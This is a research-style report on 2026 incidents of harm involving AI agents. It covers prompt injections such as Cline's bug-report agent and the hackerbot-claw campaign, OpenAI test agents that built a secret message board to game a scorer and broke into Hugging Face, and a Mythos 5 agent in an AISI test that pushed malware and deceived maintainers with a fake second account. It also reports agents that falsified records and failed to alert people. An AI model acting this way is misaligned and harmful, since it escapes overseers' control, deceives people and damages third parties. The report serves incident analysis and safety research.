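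LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post, but its figure is for downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected, since one computer can download a program more than once. OpenClaw is not malware, and Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter showing that the attack worked. Putting a program with such wide access on other people's computers without their consent is still an intrusion, so this was an actual harm, though a small one.

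Bargury's title suggests a chain of three agents, but only the one that sorted bug reports helped the attacker get in. Cline's coding agent was the product that the attacker tampered with. OpenClaw was installed at the end, and no account of the case reports that the installed copies did anything. As far as anyone knows, a person wrote the planted text and later published the release. The case therefore fails the interaction test, because the attack needed only one agent that followed a stranger's instructions.

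### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days later, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked well-known software projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that the account used OpenClaw to find its targets and that the attacks lasted from 27 to 28 February. Many projects run automatic checks on changes that outsiders propose. The account looked for checks that would run an outsider's code with access to the project's own credentials.

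Estimates of the attacker's success differ. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets but gives both four and six as the number where the attacker's code ran. Cohen (2026) confirmed three. Both Sharma and Cohen work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a popular program that checks software for security flaws. The attacker stole a credential belonging to its owner, Aqua Security, took over the project and deleted 97 past releases. This took less than 45 minutes, according to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026). Aqua Security soon restored public access and republished the latest version, but some users could not download the program normally in the meantime. The attacker also stole a credential that allowed changes to another very popular project, and nobody has established whether it was used.

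Accounts differ on how independent the attacker's agent was. Robinson (2026) called the campaign "autonomous" in the security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, and so did Sharma. Cohen, whose analysis is more detailed, concluded that a person had chosen the targets and used a language model to carry out the work, and that the "autonomous agent" persona was partly a cover story. Some steps followed each other within seconds, which points to automation. But somebody had also started one of the account's routine jobs by hand ten times, in sessions that clustered at certain hours of the day, and the attacker made the account less conspicuous soon after the Trivy break-in.

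In this campaign, an attacker using an LLM agent clearly tried to take control of someone else's agent. The ambient-code project used Claude to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the reviewer's standing instructions with orders to deface a page and approve the change. Claude identified the trick within 82 seconds, refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried a subtler version, which Claude also refused. Sharma notes that the reviewer's permissions would not have let it alter any files even if it had followed the attacker's instructions.

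The attacker also used Aqua Security's stolen credentials to publish a malicious add-on for a code editor. It was written to start any of five coding agents it found on a developer's computer and prompt them to collect and send out passwords. At the time, Cohen found no victims and no sign of the visible trace that one version would have left on GitHub, but another version could have sent the data through private channels.

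### An AI company's stolen keys

The best evidence that planted text did serious damage is a case in Anthropic's 2026 report. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its credentials, including keys that gave paid access to several developers' models. The attacker used the stolen keys to continue attacking that company and others, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

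This attacker also ran agents in parallel to look for and exploit weaknesses. Anthropic does not say whether one of those agents or a person planted the instructions, though the result would probably have been the same. It also doesn't name the company, and there is no known public account of the case from an outside source.

| Attack | Who was harmed | Realised harm | Whose agents acted |
|---|---|---|---|
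| Cline release | Cline and developers who installed it | An unwanted program on their computers | Cline's bug-report agent |
| Trivy takeover | Aqua Security and Trivy's users | A hijacked project and deleted releases | The attacker's |
| Text planted for ambient-code's reviewer | Nobody | None | The attacker's, and the reviewer, which refused |
| Add-on aimed at developers' agents | No known victim | None known | No developer's agent, as far as is known |
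| AI company's testing system | The company | Stolen keys, which the attacker used | The company's testing system, and possibly the attacker's |

Agents clearly acted on both sides in only one case, and that attack failed, so it counts as attempted conflict between agents, with a person probably behind one of them. The harms that did occur either needed only one agent or would very likely have happened if a person had typed the same text. Automation let the attackers try more targets in less time, which probably increased the number of victims, but that is different from harm caused by agents affecting each other.

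### Has planted text spread by itself?

A self-spreading prompt injection would be a much stronger case of multi-agent harm. An agent that obeyed the text would also copy it to a place where other agents would read it, and some of those would copy it again. Whether it kept spreading would depend on how many agents each copy reached and what share of them obeyed. Suppose each copy reaches 20 agents. If 4% obey, each affected agent affects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after affecting about five agents. If 6% obey, the average is 1.2, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents that have not yet read the text.

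Researchers have produced such text in laboratories, but none of the attacks described here is a confirmed case outside the laboratory. In the Cline attack, the planted text affected one agent, and a person used the stolen credential. The add-on could have given the same orders to many agents, but it would have reached them through an online store. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies repeated the technique on each one. Even Anderson mentions self-perpetuating injections only as a subject of research.

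The attack on ambient-code probably came closest. According to Sharma, Claude warned in its review that if the project had accepted the change, every later Claude session there would have read the malicious instructions. Fooling one reviewer could therefore have helped expose many other agents. But the reviewer refused the instructions, and even if it hadn't, they would have stayed within that project unless something copied them elsewhere.

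It is still unclear whether self-spreading text has caused harm elsewhere, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and most companies keep their agents' logs private. An outbreak that passed through three companies and then died out could easily look like three separate attacks.

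## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to message each other and used it to organise the attack. No person had asked for the attack or chosen Hugging Face as the target, whereas a person seems to have chosen the victims in the earlier hacking campaigns.

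The case is also unusually well documented. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account, and OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, read the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the researchers found.

### The test and the shared package store

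The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives an agent a program and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, in order to measure the models' full hacking ability.

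Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them Artifactory, a store of software packages that ran on its own network. The agents all used the same copy, which did not hide one user's activity from the others.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in the version customers could already use.

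Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An agent with an impossible task had nothing left to try except cheating. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussions, probably because they had more time to look around.

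### From the first note to the disclosure

The messages began two months before the attack, during training unrelated to hacking. An agent needed a protein database file it could not access, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note |
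| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of Artifactory makes it crash |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates and installs a fresh copy, which erases the messages |
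| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards and reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face access keys that users had exposed online, and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents get internal files from Hugging Face, then run their own commands on its servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain high-level access to several groups of servers, though many other agents stop running |
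| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points to the observations in May and the alert of 27 June. After the crash in July, OpenAI fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights. But according to its report, the leaders responsible for security incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. The new copy of Artifactory still let agents communicate, and they were doing so again about a day after the tests resumed.

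*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's first notice described "tens of thousands of automated actions". The next day, before it knew that the attackers were its own agents, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### An attack to fool a check that did not exist

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in a forbidden way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Hundreds of agents still spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging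 Face.

The two main reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the reasons in their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The scorer was mentioned by 97 agents and solutions or records of other attempts by 89, so most mentioned both. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

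An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully. Still, their explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents already had the flags. If it is right, securing the answers better would probably not have stopped the agents, because they were looking for the scorer, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

Many agents had only a vague idea of what they would find. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, JAN183411, had reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had enough budget left to help others.

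### Assignments, vetoes and sacrificed runs

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. That rate can't be generalized to all of OpenAI's agents, because most of the tens of thousands it had launched never used the board, and those that did had mostly gone looking for a way to cheat.

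The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a newer agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to the newcomer. This successor became the most important early coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

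Its assignments covered three main approaches. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, others to alter the records of their own work, and others to interfere with the scoring. None found a general way to pass the impossible tasks before 13 July. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, other agents, including JAN183411, took over most of the coordination and directed newcomers to particular jobs.

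The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to wait, or VETO to block a plan. This sometimes worked well. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another announced that it would step in, waited for objections, and replaced the missing file. In another case, an agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

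Some experiments could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, so the coordinators assigned "recruiters" to persuade agents to volunteer. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or that expected to fail because they had already seen a forbidden flag. On 9 July, one agent agreed to try to force its sandbox to restart. It never reported back, and within minutes the others were warning each other not to repeat the experiment.

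An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before a similar test, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Despite the dramatic language, these agents were giving up only a chance of passing a test, and they did not always do so. The agent that had first suggested one kind of risky experiment set it up on itself, then removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment endangered its own result for too little benefit.

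### The agents that had doubts

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part, calling it malicious activity. Another used stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. These doubts rarely had much effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

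The clearest case of restraint came from an agent called 38148c. Another agent had found a way to send email and asked the board whether to write to a real researcher requesting access to a private dataset. 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the other agent dropped it. But 38148c had found and posted the Hugging Face keys, and it later found a way to get internal files from the company's servers.

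No agent is known to have alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, where most of the other readers were agents involved in the same cheating.

This is a different failure from not recognising the problem. An agent that knows an action is wrong might still report it if it had clear instructions and an easy way to reach someone. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published its exact instructions. Wijk and colleagues say only that each agent was clearly told to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

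### What the agents damaged

The harm to Hugging Face was real, and both companies have confirmed the break-in. According to OpenAI's report, the agents:

- ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run its live service
- gained full control of at least one of them
- obtained passwords and keys for its cloud services, its code and its internal messaging system
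- downloaded four private collections of source code
- copied data from private datasets and placed some of it in public parts of the site, in at least one case in encrypted form

An agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live service.

Another victim was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer was running an application that required no login, and agents took control of the rented environment around it. They used it to reach the internet more freely and to launch parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was never compromised. Agents also used exposed login details to store files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name.

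The agents also harmed OpenAI. They crashed Artifactory on 4 July. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI had to rebuild several systems and stopped all work with the research model.

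OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked. It found no evidence that any of its systems had run the altered software agents had planted in Artifactory. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues estimate what the incident cost. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. The request was for help with future attacks, so the figure gives little indication of the losses from this one.

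### Would lone agents have done the same?

Applying the interaction test means estimating how much of this would have happened if the agents had been unable to communicate. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed alone. In some cases this is almost certain. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from what the scorer does next. Agents on the board got round this by leaving behind programs that sent information to the others.

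But the milestones that Wijk and colleagues list concern the scorer, the easier versions of the tasks, the agents' records and shared tools such as the Modal customer's environment. The list does not include the break-in at Hugging Face. They also say in a footnote that they could not tell how hard each milestone was, or how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Anthropic's comparison of teams with single agents is another reason not to assume that a group always does better.

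The difficulty of each step matters a great deal. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, each agent has the same chance *p* of managing any one of them, and 500 agents try. If they work alone, one agent has to manage all three. If they share everything, it is enough for somebody to manage each step:

chance that at least one lone agent succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*³)⁵⁰⁰

chance that the sharing group succeeds = (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰)³

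| Chance of managing a step | 500 agents working alone | 500 agents sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 5% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Sharing helps enormously when each step is hard, but very little when each step is fairly easy. These numbers are invented, and real copies of one model are less independent than the example assumes because they tend to get stuck in the same places. But the example illustrates why it is hard to judge how much cooperation helped the agents without knowing how difficult the attack was for one of them.

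There is some evidence that the break-in was not very difficult. One agent, 38148c, managed two of the main steps, finding the keys and then the way to get internal files. OpenAI's report attributes the main chain of the attack to "an instance" of the research model, although Wijk and colleagues trace the next step, running commands, to another agent, JAN183411. An agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face key on 13 May to look for a file, though it does not seem to have broken into the company's servers.

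The evidence for interaction is stronger for how the attack started and spread. PHASEONE10841 had suggested looking for Hugging Face keys, and 38148c apparently took up the search because another agent had assigned it the task. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before agents learned that they could read Hugging Face's internal files, and more than 90% were taking part soon afterwards. They reused each other's keys and methods, and within 13 hours of running the first command they had high-level access to several groups of servers.

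Without the message board, one persistent agent might well have broken into Hugging Face on a smaller scale, but it is very unlikely that hundreds would have attacked the company within a day. The incident therefore passes the interaction test, at least for the size and speed of the attack, and it is the best-documented harm from interacting LLM agents so far. The agents also colluded, since they cooperated against the rules of their test. The crash of 4 July passes the interaction test more easily, because the combined traffic of many agents caused it.

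OpenAI could settle more of this by running the same tasks with and without a message board, in a properly sealed copy of the environment, and counting how many agents try to attack an outside company. It has not published such a comparison and has restricted access to the research model.

### How agents took up each other's goals

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had given every agent in the attack an ExploitGym task, and none had instructions to attack Hugging Face. Many probably adopted that goal on their own once they saw that it might help them pass. But among the 100 agents whose reasons Wijk and colleagues sorted, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. OpenAI lists messages that led other agents away from their goals as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

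This resembles a self-spreading prompt injection in that an agent read a message, changed what it was doing and posted messages that drew in others. But no outsider had planted the text, and most of the agents already aimed to fool the scorer. The mistaken belief that the scorer would check their records also spread between agents, although those that read the ExploitGym paper could have made the same mistake independently.

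The agents often helped each other with projects that did nothing for their own results. OpenAI attributes this habit to legitimate training, in which its models learn to divide work among subagents through an official collaboration tool. According to its report, the models then began to use improvised channels even when that tool was switched off, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

OpenAI bases this on a review of chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. This is good evidence that the behaviour got worse during training, but weaker evidence that the collaboration tool originally caused it, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without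 the tool.

OODA Loop's *What Happened* gives a less flattering explanation, which is that models in training built a message board, used it to share ways of hacking and cheating, and were then trained on the results. OpenAI's report supports part of this. It says the research model's training overlapped with the period when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. Both explanations could be true, since official teamwork may have given the models the idea of cooperating, and rewards for successful cheating may have taught them where to do it.

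Such behaviour can also arise without OpenAI's particular training. In the same month, agents running on an Anthropic model left messages for each other in a UK government test. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible as a partial one. It is uncomfortable because companies want their agents to work well in teams, and a model that learns to cooperate with other agents also has to learn when it shouldn't.

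### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the records they read came from the last week of that period. They also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. They could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

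They also could not use the research model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved. They could read what its copies had done but not test how it would behave if, for example, the tasks were possible or the instructions stricter. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

The amount of text was another problem. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a disguised, malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but say that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

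Agents had falsified at least 96 of the records, or about 7%, to show something other than what they had done. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. More extensive falsification would have been harder to spot.

Critics argued that an investigation with these restrictions should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates METR and Redwood could examine, could remove non-public information from the text, and would decide whether to invite them back. The two groups took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which the groups valued at about $400,000.

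The investigators had partly conceded the point in a footnote, writing that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They also persuaded OpenAI to provide more data. On their second visit they had records for only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, but by the third they had more than 90% of all activity on the board.

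These limits affect some findings more than others. There is little doubt that the break-in happened, because Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and the two companies later matched the stolen keys. The approximate number of agents is also fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. The agents' motives are the least certain, because the evidence is one AI model's interpretation of what the agents wrote about themselves.

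### Since the August reports

OpenAI now has AI monitors that read agents' chains of thought during training and tests. It says this system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of a customer product. Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, and it had improved its detection methods with hindsight. In July, the agents also discussed their plans openly, which made them easier to catch.

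According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood have since spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In a 6 October post, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

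In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reported. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Those disclosures suggest that OpenAI is not the only company whose agents have got out of tests, but they are evidence of multi-agent harm only if the agents had influenced one another.

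## AI agents that left messages for each other in a UK government test

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, agents in a British test also began targeting outsiders and leaving each other messages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the test. These messages had far less effect than those at OpenAI. The most serious attack was largely the work of one agent, and it failed because people noticed the malicious code.

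AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

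On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so it learned of the earlier actions only by reviewing the records.

### A bug fix that contained malware

One Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its challenge and found a project that had nothing to do with the test. It hid malicious code in what looked like a fix for a crash and asked the project's maintainers to accept it. This is called a supply-chain attack because anyone who later installed the project would also have installed the malicious code.

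The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a diagram of the attack from AISI's technical report. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers. It also posted a bug report with a hidden command so that somebody's AI coding assistant might run it.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied this and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It then used a second account to vouch for the code, after reasoning that waiting a few minutes would make the comment look independent. The agent also used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". The maintainer still refused the change.

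### Accounts left for the next agent

The agents ran on separate virtual machines but could still communicate because they could all post on the same public website. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI found that later agents had discovered and used them.

*AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, describes a shared GitHub repository that the agents used as a message board. One agent wrote rules for the others, asking them to remember that they shared a limit on requests and to post any solutions they found.

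Agents in the test cooperated with each other, and they also left material to try to trick outsiders' AI systems.

| What an agent left online | Likely reader | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to collaborate | Other agents in the test | No known joint attack |
| Accounts and files, with instructions | Other agents in the test | Later agents used them |
| An exposed access token | Perhaps nobody | GPT-5.6 Sol used it, without success |
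| A bug report with a hidden command | Outsiders' coding agents | No agent is known to have obeyed |
| A fake notice that the malicious change had been approved | The next AI agent to read it | None known |

AISI's public summary does not give the number of agents that used what others had left. AISI probably counted every such use as an unsanctioned action. If so, at most nine agents did this, because only ten runs contained any unsanctioned action and the agent in at least one of those runs had left the accounts behind. By comparison, Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

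The later agents do not seem to have gained much. According to Noqta, a technology site, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that another agent had left exposed, but its setup never worked. The other agent was presumably running on Mythos 5, since no other model took unsanctioned actions. If so, this is a rare case of an agent using something left by an agent from a different company. But it may not have been cooperation, because an agent can use an exposed token without the other agent's help. A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog wrote that Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run where it took unsanctioned actions.

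A leftover account could still have been useful to other agents. When AISI later tested Mythos 5 on similar simulated challenges, the model gave up on attacks mainly for practical reasons, such as failing to get an email address or a GitHub account. Suppose only one agent in ten can get past the sign-up checks. The other nine are stuck unless that agent posts its login details. By posting them, an agent that never meant to attack anyone could make an attack easier for the others, but nobody has shown that this happened in July.

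Sharing also undermines the test. An agent that starts with a predecessor's notes has an easier task, so its score is a weaker measure of what the model can do alone. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, which should also have stopped agents in later tests from finding it.

### One agent with several accounts

In the passage Willison quotes from AISI's technical report, the agent used a second account it had created to pretend to review the malicious code. Willison called this a "second agent", but the same agent was using both accounts, so the fake reviewers don't make this a multi-agent attack.

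AISI says one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. No published report describes that agent relying on another agent's notes or accounts to carry out the attack.

A later experiment comes close to the interaction test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set up 100 simulated hacking challenges, gave them to one model at a time, and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

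| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | None |

The scenarios started after several failed attempts at the challenge, so 60% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in an ordinary hacking test. The low figures for Anthropic's later models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that somebody was testing their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated. But the experiment is good evidence that Mythos 5 does not need encouragement from other agents to attempt this kind of attack.

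### Faulty instructions

In some runs, AISI had given the agents the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible unless they went beyond the intended task. OpenAI's agents had also mostly turned to each other on tasks that no model had solved, so impossible tasks may be a common cause of such behaviour. But AISI notes that this can't fully explain it, since agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

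AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. Schneier read the prompt, which AISI published, and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes and broken no rules. According to the reader's summary under the post, the prompt also included an instruction not to give up if the first approach failed. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters.

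These criticisms are fair, but clearer rules might not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Long-running agents regularly replace the record of their work with a shorter summary, so the researchers could edit that summary to change the information Mythos 5 had about its earlier work. When they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 attempts. A rule in the original prompt might have worked better than one in a summary, but the experiment did not test that.

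### Did the agent know its targets were real?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, investigated this by adding up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on, with a simulator producing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the attack. When asked, it usually answered, after about four clarifications, that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. When allowed to carry on, it continued the attack every time, even with all 16 clarifications.

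The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It frequently cited a project file with instructions for Claude as a sign of a planted target, although many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. It sometimes argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

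They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded models for finishing tasks. They acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is indirect, because they did not have details of Anthropic's training. They also relied on what the model wrote about itself, and the follow-up took place in a simulation. Still, the model's answers didn't match its actions, which makes it hard to explain the attack as a simple misunderstanding.

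### Real targets, no known harm

AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated in October that there had been none. The attack on the open-source project is therefore best graded as attempted, though the maintainer and Demir lost some time to it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code also ran it in an isolated environment, briefly giving the agent access to that environment. This was technically an intrusion, but the person had taken precautions against it.

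Agents certainly left each other messages and reused each other's accounts on a real website. Anderson, who listed the case among three predicted dangers that had come true, was right about that behaviour. But nobody has traced a loss or a successful attack to it, so the claim that such sharing makes attacks more harmful is still a hypothesis in this case. At Hugging Face, there is evidence that sharing made the attack larger and faster.

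These judgements rely heavily on AISI's investigation of its own test. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. METR is not known to have published findings from that review.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. By then it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. Internet controls could also help with the multi-agent problem, because an agent that can download tools but not post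 anything cannot leave messages for others.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems during three hacking tests, and later found a fourth case. A configuration mistake had connected the agents to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. Some of these cases caused worse harm than AISI's. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software for the programming language Python, and 15 systems installed it. The agent then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records.

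These harms actually occurred, but Anthropic found that each agent had worked alone and never tried to coordinate with another. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so the copies evidently shared a weakness, but Anthropic does not report that the attacks did more damage together than they would have separately. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. A second search started from 481 million records, including logs from subagents, and found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents as well.

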